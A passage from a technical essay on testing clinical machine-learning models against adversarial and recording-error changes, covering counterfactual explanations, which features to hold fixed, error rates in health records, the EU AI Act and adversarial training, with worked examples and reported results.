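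Whether a feature is fixed also depends on how the modeller defines it. In a test on 30,000 credit-card customers, some models left people without recourse because of a column that recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted. Ustun and colleagues propose replacing it with a column for recent defaults, which a person can eventually change. A clinical model could similarly use whether a patient has smoked in the past year instead of whether she has ever smoked.

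### Feasible paths in FACE

An action can be permitted and still be out of reach in one step. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of an unsuccessful mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary, which may be hard unless he first gains new skills. Their algorithm looks for a route through the records of real people:

1. Treat each person in the training data as a point, and connect pairs who are close together.
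2. Remove any connection that would require an impossible change, such as a different sex or a lower age.
3. Give each remaining connection a length that increases with the distance between the two people and decreases with the density of the data halfway between them.
4. Keep as possible destinations only people in well-populated regions for whom the model confidently predicts the desired outcome.
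5. Find the shortest route to one of these destinations.

(The printed pseudocode gets the second step wrong. It disconnects two people only if they are far apart *and* the change is possible, so impossible changes stay in the graph.)

In the experiments, the length of a connection was its distance multiplied by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the estimated density at the midpoint. A single step of 1.5 through a sparse region with $p = 0.1$ therefore has a length of $1.5 \times 2.30 = 3.45$. Two steps of 1 each through a denser region with $p = 0.5$ have a total length of $2 \times 0.69 = 1.39$, so FACE selects the detour.

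For a patient with a body mass index of 40, the route to 28 might pass through patients with indices of 36 and 32. This is more believable than a single jump, but those patients may have had the same weight for years, so the data don't show that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, therefore calls the link between such a path and actionability a hypothesis. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial points and on handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of intermediate images. Neither test could show whether a person can follow the suggested route.

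### The same search with a different aim

FACE and the integer program both produce counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The idea entered machine learning through *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Their method minimises

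$$(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where $s$ is the score that the person wants and $d$ is the distance from the original row. The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises a distance plus a penalty for not yet having changed the prediction.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how similar the results are. If the model is linear with weights $w$, $f(x)$ is the current score and $d$ is squared $L_2$ distance, Wachter's method changes the row by

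$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

With $s = 0$, this approaches the DeepFool step as $\lambda$ approaches zero. For model A in the earlier worked example, DeepFool moves the patient by 0.5. The counterfactual method moves her in the same direction by 0.47 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and by 0.497 when it is 0.01. (Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the two are equal at $\lambda = \|w\|_2^2/(\|w\|_2^2 - 1)$, but putting that value into their own formula gives a step of only 0.20 for model A.)

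They also compared the methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then correlated the rankings. Average correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same type, whether they followed gradients or used a generative model to keep rows realistic. Methods of different types agreed less. On the Adult data, the correlation between DeepFool and one generative method was 0.63. The comparison treated every feature as actionable, so it shows how similar the searches are when nothing is fixed. For a linear model, applying the same mask to both searches would leave them just as similar.

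Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard them as formally equivalent but different in meaning. A person can learn something from a change to her income, but not from a change to thousands of pixels. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that they differ formally, because the model must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual correctly. He imagines a model that is always right. It has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as an image of a 3 changed enough to count as a 9.

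Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different prediction, whereas an adversarial example only needs to be close. He considers this difference less important. An attacker can use an example slightly further away than necessary, but an unnecessary change in an explanation may mislead the person who receives it.

His loan example shows why the true label matters. A bank gives an applicant a counterfactual explanation by telling her that she would get the loan if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. If she instead gets the loan by claiming two pets she doesn't have, the altered application is an adversarial example, because her ability to repay has not changed.

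Freiesleben's requirement is the right one for clinical tests, but his definition needs an amendment because it compares the prediction with the correct label for the altered *input*. That works for the pets, because a person who really had two more pets would be no more likely to repay. It fails for the man whose glucose the clerk mistyped. Nearly everyone with a true fasting glucose of 160 has diabetes, so "diabetes" is the correct label for his altered row, and the model's misdiagnosis does not count as a misclassification under the definition. For the same reason, a model that correctly labels every accurate row can still misdiagnose a patient whose row contains an error. When only the record changes, the tester should compare the prediction with the patient's own diagnosis.

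### Checking whether a change is more than a trick

*Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024) presents a method intended to find changes that improve a person's real prospects and reject those that only fool the model. The first step searches for a change that takes little effort and brings the predicted probabilities close to a target, such as a diabetes risk of at most 25%. A mask keeps immutable features fixed, a penalty discourages values outside the permitted ranges, and rounding handles categories.

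In the second step, a separate network, the verifier, checks the result. Friedbaum and colleagues train it on pairs of people from the original data to estimate the probability that both belong to the same class. The main model $M$ implies an estimate of this probability too, so the method compares the two:

$$\Delta = \Big|\, V(x, \tilde{x}) - \sum_i M_i(x)\, M_i(\tilde{x}) \,\Big|.$$

Here $V$ is the verifier's estimate, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered row and $M_i$ is the probability that the main model gives to class $i$. Suppose that a change lowers a patient's predicted risk of diabetes from 80% to 20%. The main model's predictions then imply a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ that the two rows have the same label. If the verifier's estimate is 0.35, the two figures are close and the method accepts the change. If the estimate is 0.75, it is far above the main model's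 figure, which suggests that the change has caused the main model to make an error. Friedbaum and colleagues set the cut-off so that the method would reject 10% of genuine pairs from different classes.

Tests of the method used income, law-school, credit and diabetes data. The diabetes data came from an American telephone survey of 250,000 people. In the diabetes test, body mass index, smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, access to healthcare, education and income could change. Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, existing heart disease and general health were among the fixed features. The burden of each change was measured in points of body mass index, and starting regular exercise counted the same as losing one point.

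The table shows the share of people whom each method brought close enough to the target, before and after verification. The largest change allowed was 8 points of body mass index for diabetes and the equivalent of a rise of four standard deviations in grades for law school, where the target was an 85% chance of passing the bar exam. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals for each person.

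| Method | Diabetes, before | Diabetes, after | Law school, before | Law school, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations | 95% | 59% | 99% | 99% |
| Wachter's method | 47% | 29% | 95% | 91% |
| DiCE | 55% | 37% | 93% | 92% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

The verifier rejected every successful Carlini-Wagner example in the law-school data. In the diabetes data, the attack had no successes even before verification, so the lack of successes afterward is no evidence that the verifier can catch attacks on health data. The law-school result may also overstate how well the verifier works, because the attack could alter fixed features and produce values that no real person could have. Such rows may be easier to reject than realistic ones that fool the model.

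On the diabetes data, the verifier rejected 33% to 38% of the successes of each of the other three methods. The new method's lead therefore comes from the search, not from producing a smaller share of suspect changes. It was also the only method designed to minimise the costs that Friedbaum and colleagues used to compare all the methods.

The threshold for "close enough" was also generous. Friedbaum and colleagues measure the distance to the target by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the table counts anything within 0.5 as a success. With natural logarithms, a predicted diabetes risk of 72% is within 0.5 of the 25% target, so some of the successes may be people whose predicted risk was still above 50%.

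Nobody followed these people to see whether their health improved. The verifier had the same design and training data as the main model, so both could make the same mistake and agree. Friedbaum and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the verifier can perform on new people than on its training data, but with many features the bound shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With 250,000 people and about 20 features, its main term is still above 0.5, so the bound guarantees little here.

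Another problem is that each training pair consists of two different people, whereas the method has to judge the same person before and after a change. Even if the verifier correctly learns that people with a body mass index of 25 seldom have diabetes, that does not establish what will happen to a patient with an index of 33 if she loses weight.

### The causal objection

The diabetes test let body mass index fall while blood pressure stayed fixed. In a real patient, losing weight usually lowers blood pressure too. Critics of simple recourse methods object that a person cannot change one feature without changing what it affects.

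Three variables are enough to show the difference: weight, blood pressure and stroke. Suppose that a model flags a patient for a high risk of stroke when the score

$$z = 0.02(\text{weight} - 90) + 0.04(\text{pressure} - 140)$$

is above zero. A man who weighs 100 kg and has a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg scores 0.6. Suppose also that each kilogram he loses lowers his pressure by 1 mmHg, and that lower pressure reduces his real risk of stroke.

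If an attack holds the man's blood pressure fixed, each kilogram of weight loss lowers the score by only 0.02, so he has to lose 30 kg to bring it to zero. In reality, losing weight also lowers his blood pressure, which lowers the score by another 0.04 per kilogram, so he needs to lose only 10 kg. A tester who ignored this effect would overestimate the necessary weight loss by a factor of three, and might also call the new prediction an error although the man's true risk has fallen.

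A zero in the mask can mean either that the patient cannot change his blood pressure directly or that his blood pressure will stay the same. For a dieting patient, the first can be true while the second is false.

The objection does not apply to someone who edits the record. If a tamperer changes the weight to 90 kg, the stored pressure stays at 150 and the score falls only to 0.4. To remove the flag by editing the weight alone, the tamperer must enter 70 kg. The man's risk of stroke has not changed, so the result is an adversarial example. Only features that the software computes from weight, such as body mass index, would change automatically. The regression method of Itzhakev and colleagues, which updates dependent features after every change, would therefore suit the dieting patient better than the tamperer.

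A feature can also predict an outcome without causing it. Friedbaum and colleagues describe earlier work by König and colleagues on recourse that must improve the true outcome. In a clinical equivalent, a patient who stops carrying a walking stick might lower her predicted risk of falling but not her real risk. Friedbaum and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from adversarial weakness, since a tiny change in a feature that does cause the outcome can also change a model's prediction too much.

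Researchers can write causal relations into the set of permitted actions or estimate those relations. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines strict rules from users with softer ones derived from the data by causal inference.

### Evidence that the label is preserved

The most direct check is to measure again. If a new blood sample gives the man a glucose of 106, the recorded 160 was false and the model's flag was an error. A repeat test is less useful when the change is real but temporary. A woman with diabetes who takes a relative's tablets may have a low glucose on both days, although HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, would probably still be high. Most attack studies use stored data, and nobody can test those patients again. A repeat measurement also can't supply the correct answer for a model that predicts death, because the outcome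 is in the future.

Clinicians can instead review the original and altered rows and judge whether the diagnosis should be the same. They need information beyond the row, because a doctor who sees only a glucose of 160 will suspect diabetes, which is also what the model predicts. Freiesleben notes that true labels often come from experts, that experts may disagree, and that an unrealistic input may have no correct label. Discarding the rows on which reviewers disagree would make the model look more robust than it is, because many of those rows would describe borderline patients, for whom the smallest changes flip a prediction.

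A causal model can estimate what would happen to a patient if a feature really changed, including changes that nobody has tried. The estimate depends on effects that may be uncertain. In the stroke example, if each kilogram lost lowered the man's pressure by 0.5 mmHg instead of 1, he would have to lose 15 kg instead of 10. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect of losing weight, but his own response may differ from the average. Causal models can also have adversarial examples. *Toward an Understanding of Adversarial Examples in Clinical Trials* (Papangelou, Sechidis and colleagues, 2018) introduces "adversarial patients" for models that estimate how trial participants would have fared under a different treatment.

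## Can holding too many features fixed hide a real weakness?

A mask that holds too many features fixed makes a model look safer than it is, because it understates what a real attacker can change. An attack without constraints has the opposite problem, since it overstates what a patient or coder could do. For model A in the earlier worked example, the shortest attack has a length of 1.3 when age is fixed, but only 0.5 if somebody can edit the age column. In that case, a tester who had fixed age and declared the model safe up to 1.0 would be wrong.

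As the table of inputs and actors showed, somebody can alter each recorded value, and records also contain unintentional errors. A mask keeps a feature at its recorded value even if that value is wrong. If a record lists the wrong sex for a patient and sex is masked, the attack starts with that error and keeps it throughout.

### How often the "fixed" fields are wrong

Birth dates are usually right, but the errors can be large. Cardinal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, compared two record systems at one English health trust. Among 126,904 people with the same NHS number in both, 0.49% had birth dates that disagreed. Only the day differed in 44% of these cases and only the month in 28%, which hardly matters to a model that reads age in years. But the average gap across all the mismatches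 was 772 days. Since a wrong day adds at most 30 days and a wrong month at most 334, the dates in the remaining cases, about one person in 700, must have differed by more than six years on average. A five-year error was enough to remove the flag from the woman in the diabetes example.

Comparing two systems misses any error they share, and staff had copied some patients' details from one system to the next. *Detecting contaminated birthdates using generalized additive models* cites earlier work that found a higher error rate, with 1.5% of birth dates wrong in a public health dataset of more than 20,000 patients.

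Errors in recorded sex are about as rare. Recorded gender differed between Cardinal's two systems for 0.33% of people, some of whom may have changed gender between the entries. *Genetic sex validation for sample tracking in next-generation sequencing clinical testing* reports that genetic and recorded sex differed for 0.44% of samples. That figure includes mixed-up samples, and the true error rate may be up to twice as high because the comparison misses swaps between two people of the same sex.

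Past diagnoses are harder to check, since wrong ones usually look plausible. In *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions*, Cai, DeBerardinis and colleagues (2024) looked for diagnoses that the patient's sex rules out. They used All of Us, an American research programme that combines health records with surveys and genetic data. Of the participants with any sex-specific diagnosis, 0.86% had an impossible one. The records of 209 men, for example, contained a finding related to pregnancy. Genetic data confirmed the stated sex of all 978 people the team could check, so the diagnoses were wrong. This method would miss a false diagnosis of a heart attack, so the share of people with some wrong diagnosis is almost certainly higher.

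Diagnoses that affect payment can be much less reliable. In *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations 462 Million*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed acute stroke codes that a private insurer had submitted for 97 people. Each code came from a physician's record, and no hospital had recorded an acute stroke for that person that year. The medical notes supported none of the 97 codes. HHS OIG's *Toolkit To Help Decrease Improper Payments in Medicare Advantage* reports that about 70% of codes were unsupported across its audits up to November 2023. The auditors chose codes they already suspected, so neither figure is a general error rate. But a mask that fixes "previous stroke" because a stroke can't be undone would hold all 97 unsupported codes fixed as if they were correct.

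*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) shows that patients also notice mistakes. Among its 29,656 survey respondents, one in five of those who had read a visit note reported a mistake in it, and 40% of those who reported one thought it serious. Wrong diagnoses and medical histories were among the most common very serious errors. These are patients' judgements about written notes, and the coded fields that a model reads may differ from those notes.

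Recorded race is the least reliable of the supposedly fixed fields. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked the parents of 4,333 children in Michigan to state their child's race and compared the answers with the records. The two matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system, and for 79% to 88% after the team merged the categories into five or six. Adults' records may be somewhat better. According to *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, 13% of 117 inpatients at one American centre gave a race that differed from their record.

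### A model that relies on age and sex

Wrong values matter only if the model uses them. In *Precision Adverse Drug Reactions Prediction with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this for PreciseADR, a model that predicts which side effects a patient will have. They built it from 279,299 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. It uses the patient's age, sex, weight, diseases and drugs, along with a graph that links patients to the diseases and drugs they have in common.

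Gao and colleagues altered the sex, the age or both in the test data and remeasured the AUC. For gastric haemorrhage, altering sex reduced the AUC by 14%, altering age by 9%, and altering both by 26%. The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that either feature partly makes up for an error in the other. The paper does not specify whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points. If the AUC started at 0.84, the model's average for side effects related to gender, altering both features would lower it to 0.62 if the reduction is relative, or 0.58 if it is in percentage points.

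An attack that held age and sex fixed could not have revealed this dependence. However, the experiment was not itself an attack, since Gao and colleagues had no particular actor in mind and do not describe searching for the value that would most harm each patient's prediction. They also presented gastric haemorrhage as an example from a set of side effects chosen for their link with age or sex, so the loss for a typical side effect is probably smaller.

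The experiment measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on two columns being right. The 14% loss does not estimate the harm from real recording errors, which are far rarer. If 0.33% of patients with the side effect and 0.33% of those without it had the wrong sex on record, at most 0.66% of the pairs that AUC compares would include an error, so the AUC could fall by no more than 0.7 percentage points. Hospitals can use the result to decide which fields to check most carefully, and testers can use it to decide which zeros in the mask to reconsider.

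### Three tests that vary different features

Changing a patient's sex in a table can be part of three different tests, which answer separate questions.

| | Attack by a stated actor | Recording-error test | Fairness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that vary | Those the actor can alter, including recorded age or sex if the actor can edit them | Every field that real records get wrong, including immutable ones | The protected attribute, such as sex or race |
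| New values | The most harmful ones within the budget | Random draws that follow measured errors | Another category, for every patient |
| Main result | Robust accuracy | Average loss of accuracy or AUC | Share of patients whose prediction changes |

PreciseADR's experiment is closest to a recording-error test with an unrealistically high error rate. The post-COVID study confused a recording-error test with an attack when it described FGSM as imitating laboratory noise.

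A recording-error test should copy the direction of real errors as well as their frequency. In one of the health systems that Freed and colleagues studied, parents described 265 children as Black. The record listed 71% of these children as Black, 14% as "other" and 6% as White, and was blank for 8%. Of the 1,045 children whose parents described them as White, the record listed none as Black. A test that switched race at random, equally often in each direction, would therefore list some White children as Black, which this health system didn't do, and would miss some of the errors it did make.

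A changed prediction in a fairness test is not always unfair, as with the race adjustment for kidney function. An unchanged prediction is only weak evidence of fairness, because a model that doesn't use the race column passes automatically, even if it uses the patient's postcode as a proxy for race. Changing only a patient's sex can also produce a man with a past pregnancy, an impossible record like those Cai and colleagues found. The tester then has to decide whether to leave out such patients or change their sex-specific diagnoses too.

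### The same attack under four permissions

A tester who is unsure which actor to plan for can run the same attack several times, permitting different changes each time, and report robust accuracy for each run. In an invented example, a clinic tests a random forest that uses the same five columns as the earlier diabetes model on 100 patients who all have diabetes. Before any attack, the model flags 88 of them. The permitted changes don't affect whether a patient has diabetes, so any flag lost under attack is an error.

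| Permissions | What may change | Flags lost | Measured robust accuracy | Corrected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient only | Glucose by up to 10 mg/dL, blood pressure by up to 10 mmHg | 14 | 74% | 74% |
| Patient and coder | The same, plus the hypertension code | 35 | 53% | 53% |
| One device | Glucose by up to 30 mg/dL, through a tampered meter | 20 | 68% | 68% |
| Full write access | All of the above, plus sex, and age by up to 5 years | 29 | 59% | 42% |

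The measured figure for full write access cannot be right. As with a larger budget, wider permissions leave every earlier change available, so robust accuracy $R$ under an ideal attack cannot rise. If $S_1(x)$ is the set of rows that one set of permissions allows for a patient with row $x$, and $S_2(x)$ the set that another allows, then

$$S_1(x) \subseteq S_2(x) \ \text{ for every patient} \quad \Rightarrow \quad R_2 \le R_1.$$

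An intruder with full write access can enter anything that a patient and coder could produce together, so robust accuracy should not be higher against the intruder. Its rise from 53% to 59% means the search was too weak. This can happen when a search with a limited number of attempts uses many of them on columns that have little effect.

The rule applies only when one set of permissions contains the other. A tampered meter can shift glucose further than a patient can, but it cannot remove a diagnosis code, so the rise from 53% for the patient and coder to 68% for the device is not a concern.

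The clinic can also miss a weak search if it compares only totals. Robust accuracy falls from 68% under the device attack to 59% under full write access, as it should. But suppose the clinic checks the runs patient by patient and finds that the full-access attack missed seven of the 20 patients whose flags the device attack removed, and 13 of the 35 whose flags the patient-and-coder attack removed. Together, the four runs removed the flags of 46 different patients, so robust accuracy under full write access is at most $88 - 46 = 42$%. The clinic can avoid this problem by starting each wider search from the successful rows of the narrower ones.

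Figures that fall in the right order do not prove that the searches were strong, because all four searches could have missed most of the adversarial examples. A perfect robustness score is just as ambiguous. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), a preprint, describes an XGBoost model of deaths in intensive care whose AUC did not fall at all under FGSM. The attack used the gradient of a surrogate model, a logistic regression. Eniolade acknowledges that the XGBoost model may really resist the attack, or that the surrogate's gradient may never have pointed in a harmful direction.

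The results for different permissions also help the clinic choose its defences. The model loses 21 more correct flags when both the patient and the coder can alter features than when only the patient can, so an independent check of hypertension codes might protect more patients than a check on what they ate before the blood test. If the clinic later changes who can edit the record, as the German transplant centres did, it can look up the result for the new permissions, as long as the tester included them.

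### What a report has to state

Readers can judge a mask only if the tester publishes it with reasons, and not just with the label "immutable". For the invented clinic, a usable report might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status of age | Fixed for the patient, coder and device, who cannot edit registration details; alterable by an intruder |
| Status of glucose | Alterable by the patient through diet, by a tampered meter and by an intruder |
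| Who decided | A diabetes nurse, the head of coding and the database administrator |
| Relations enforced | Age must match the birth date and the date of the visit |
| Budget | 10 or 30 mg/dL of glucose, 10 mmHg of pressure, 5 years of age, one diagnosis code |
| Clinical review | A diabetologist saw 20 of the 46 successful rows, chosen at random, and found all 20 believable |

The list of people who chose the fixed features should include the database administrator, because a clinician may know that a patient's age can't fall but not know who can edit the recorded birth date. Naming these people also lets readers ask them why they fixed a feature. Readers can't do this for the 81 features fixed in the first intensive-care attack.

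Budgets without clinical units are hard to interpret. Eniolade used an FGSM budget of 0.05 standard deviations for the intensive-care data. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 20 beats a minute, that allows a change of one beat a minute. For the breast cancer data, the budget was 0.15 in the features' raw units. This is more than the whole range of some features, such as the smoothness of a cell nucleus, and almost nothing for others, such as its area. On a scale where 1 means the AUC did not fall, logistic regression scored 0.77 on the intensive-care data and 0.004 on the breast cancer data. Eniolade attributes the difference to the scale of the features, so the two scores don't show which model is safer.

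The same audit needs a mask, meaning a list of features to hold fixed. The intensive-care model takes eight inputs, including age and sex, but the published procedure mentions no mask. Two of the three AI agents that Eniolade tested completed the audit correctly in all 18 of their runs. Hospitals may therefore be able to automate such tests, but an agent that follows a procedure without a mask will never apply one.

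Reports should state how many altered rows a clinician reviewed, because few studies can have every row checked. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) could in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a study of explanations rather than attacks, because they needed only five altered patients. They kept every change within the range of the training data, and one clinician from the team confirmed that all five cases were realistic. An attack may produce thousands of rows, so the reviewer will see only a sample. If the tester picks that sample by hand or doesn't report how many rows the clinician rejected, the review provides little evidence about the rest.

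### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act requires some resistance to adversarial examples but does not specify which inputs a test may vary. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, a category that included many medical devices when the Union adopted the law in 2024. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article sets no perturbation budget, attack method or minimum robust accuracy, and it does not mention immutable features.

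The article deals with attacks and errors in separate paragraphs. The paragraph on errors requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. A wrong birth date would fall under this requirement, so a provider that tested only deliberate attacks would have covered only part of the article.

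The cybersecurity paragraph in Article 15 of the EU AI Act begins with "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter how a system behaves. A doctor or coder who misuses a valid password doesn't obviously fit that description, although the later wording on adversarial examples doesn't specify an actor. A provider could read the paragraph narrowly and test only against outside intruders. It could also hold nearly every feature fixed and report high robust accuracy, and nothing in Article 15 expressly rules that out. The article does require the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could require providers to publish which features they held fixed and which actor the test represents.

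## Should models be trained against constrained attacks?

Training a model on adversarial examples can make it harder to fool, but in a clinic those examples should contain only changes that the relevant actor could make. The usual method, adversarial training, nests one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

For each patient, with row $x$ and correct answer $y$, the inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ that most increases the model's loss $L$, from the set $S(x)$ of changes the training attack may make. With a mask, every change in $S(x)$ is zero for the fixed features. The outer problem is to choose weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss on the altered rows low. New weights may be vulnerable to different changes, so the program repeats the search throughout training.

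The altered row keeps its original label, which can make the model less accurate if the permitted changes are large. A model that learns to ignore a fasting glucose of 160 mg/dL, in case a clerk mistyped 106, will miss patients who really have diabetes.

### What the mask changes

Suppose a model detects a disease from a genetic risk score, which nobody can change, and a laboratory value, which a patient can shift. Half of the people tested have the disease. Within each group, the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In people with the disease, the average genetic score is 0.5 and the average laboratory value is 1. In people without it, the averages are −0.5 and −1. An attack can move each input it is allowed to alter by 0.5 in the harmful direction.

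For a linear model with positive weights $w_j$ and a threshold of zero, the share of people classified correctly is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j(\mu_j-\epsilon_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu_j$ is the average of input $j$ in people with the disease and $\epsilon_j$ is how far the attack can move it. The best weights are proportional to $\mu_j-\epsilon_j$, the signal that each input still carries after the attack.

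| Training | Weights (genetic, laboratory) | No attack | Laboratory value altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5, 1 | 86.8% | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial, no mask | 0, 0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial, genetic score fixed | 0.5, 0.5 | 85.6% | 76.0% | 63.8% |

Without a mask, the training attack can erase the genetic score's whole signal, so the model stops using the score. This lowers accuracy on unaltered rows by 2.7 points. It also makes the model easier for the patient to fool than one with no adversarial training, because the model relies entirely on the one input the patient can change. With the mask, the model gives the genetic score relatively more weight and performs best against the patient's attack.

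The last column represents an intruder who can overwrite both values. The masked model performs worst of the three here, because it was trained on the assumption that nobody could change the genetic score. A hospital therefore has to decide which attacker it wants to guard against before it trains the model.

### Cheap examples against realistic attacks

Realistic adversarial examples can be slow to make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training models on unrealistic examples, which are quicker to make, protects them against realistic attacks. The tests cover three fields, none of them clinical.

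For text, the fast attack misspelt influential words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the fast attack was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, kept related figures, such as the number of packets and the total bytes, consistent with each other. For malware, the fast attack was again PGD, which changed the numbers that describe a program. The realistic one, AIMED, altered the program itself and ran it to check that it still worked. PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example, and AIMED took 45 seconds.

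The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack. The text row is for film reviews and the botnet row for one of three botnets.

| Field | No adversarial examples in training | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on easily generated examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Generating four times as many did not help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained the malware model on MOEVA examples that satisfied every listed constraint, but this did not help either. Accuracy under the AIMED attack was 75.8%, slightly lower than without such training.

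Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnet attacks, and for the botnet they examined most closely, both attacks changed the same feature most. On malware, the similarity was 0.39. AIMED also moved each program about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless one, while PGD moved it 0.02 times that distance. Because both direction and size differed, the malware result does not show which mattered more.

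For a botnet called Virut, training on unrealistic examples generated by PGD lowered the AUC on unaltered traffic from 0.800 to 0.788, while training on realistic examples lowered it to 0.719. This seems to contradict the claim that training on unrealistic examples lowers accuracy unnecessarily, but the smaller loss may be due to smaller changes. PGD stopped as soon as it had fooled the model, and its changes were about a quarter as large as those in the realistic examples.

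The experiments also provide little evidence about masks. On the botnet data, PGD changed every alterable feature and seems to have left the fixed ones unchanged. On the malware data, only 141 of 24,222 features were fixed. The examples that took little compute to generate were unrealistic mainly because they broke relations between features, whereas an unmasked attack on a patient's row also changes her age.

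The finding about direction does suggest a check that a hospital could make. For a linear model, the cosine similarity between the shortest $L_2$ attack with a mask and the shortest one without it is

$$\frac{\|m \odot w\|_2}{\|w\|_2}.$$

With age fixed, this ratio is $0.5/1.3 = 0.38$ for model A in the earlier worked example and 1 for model B, which does not use age. Unmasked examples would be as good as masked ones for training B. They would probably be a poor substitute for training A, because most of each change would be to the patient's age.

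### Defences on intensive-care data

The closest clinical evidence comes from the public intensive-care records. Simonetto and colleagues applied adversarial training to the five networks in *TabularBench*. Djilani and colleagues developed a different defence for the two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which predict by comparing a new patient with earlier patients supplied as context.

Their defence changes the context but not the model's weights. It divides the context patients into five groups, attacks one group while the others serve as context, and puts the altered rows back with their correct outcomes. It does this for each group in turn and repeats the cycle up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the patient's original row, so the changes cannot build up beyond the budget.

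In the table, "deaths found" is the share of deaths the model predicts from unaltered rows, and "under attack" is the share it still predicts after CAA, the combined gradient and evolutionary attack, alters those rows.

| Model | Deaths found, before → after defence | Under attack, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 77.5% → 78.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| TabTransformer | 75.5% → 77.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
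| VIME | 72.3% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 77.7% → 62.6% | 50.3% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 79.8% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7% → 70.7% | 30.8% → 51.5% |
| TabICL | 75.5% → 76.2% | 30.5% → 54.7% |

Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's score under attack by 19 points without lowering its score on unaltered records of patients who died. It lowered both scores for STG, although the text of *TabularBench* says that adversarial training improved robustness in every case. STG's loss under attack is probably larger than the table shows, because Djilani and colleagues measured 63.6% for the undefended network under the same attack, compared with 50.3% in the table.

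TabNet's improvement is hard to trust, because the table counts only patients who died. A useless model that predicted death for everybody would score 100% in both columns. After adversarial training, TabNet predicted 98.4% of deaths, possibly because it flags far too many survivors. On the loan data, however, the same training made TabNet stop recognising any of the cases it was supposed to flag.

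Djilani and colleagues report how their defence affected all patients, including survivors. Overall accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.4% for TabPFNv2 and from 83.6% to 81.5% for TabICL. For TabICL, that is 21 more errors per 1,000 patients. Since TabICL correctly predicted slightly more deaths than before, the extra errors must be false alarms. Ward staff might accept them in exchange for a 24-point gain in robust accuracy, but only if they expect somebody to tamper with the records.

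Adjusting the foundation models' weights, which is closer to ordinary adversarial training, hardly helped. When training used CAA, robust accuracy rose to 31.1% for TabPFNv2 and 32.2% for TabICL. When training used only the weaker gradient attack, CAPGD, robust accuracy fell to 25.7% and 14.8%. Changing the context worked better with either attack. But both defended foundation models were still less robust than undefended RLN, so a hospital worried about tampering might do better to choose a different model.

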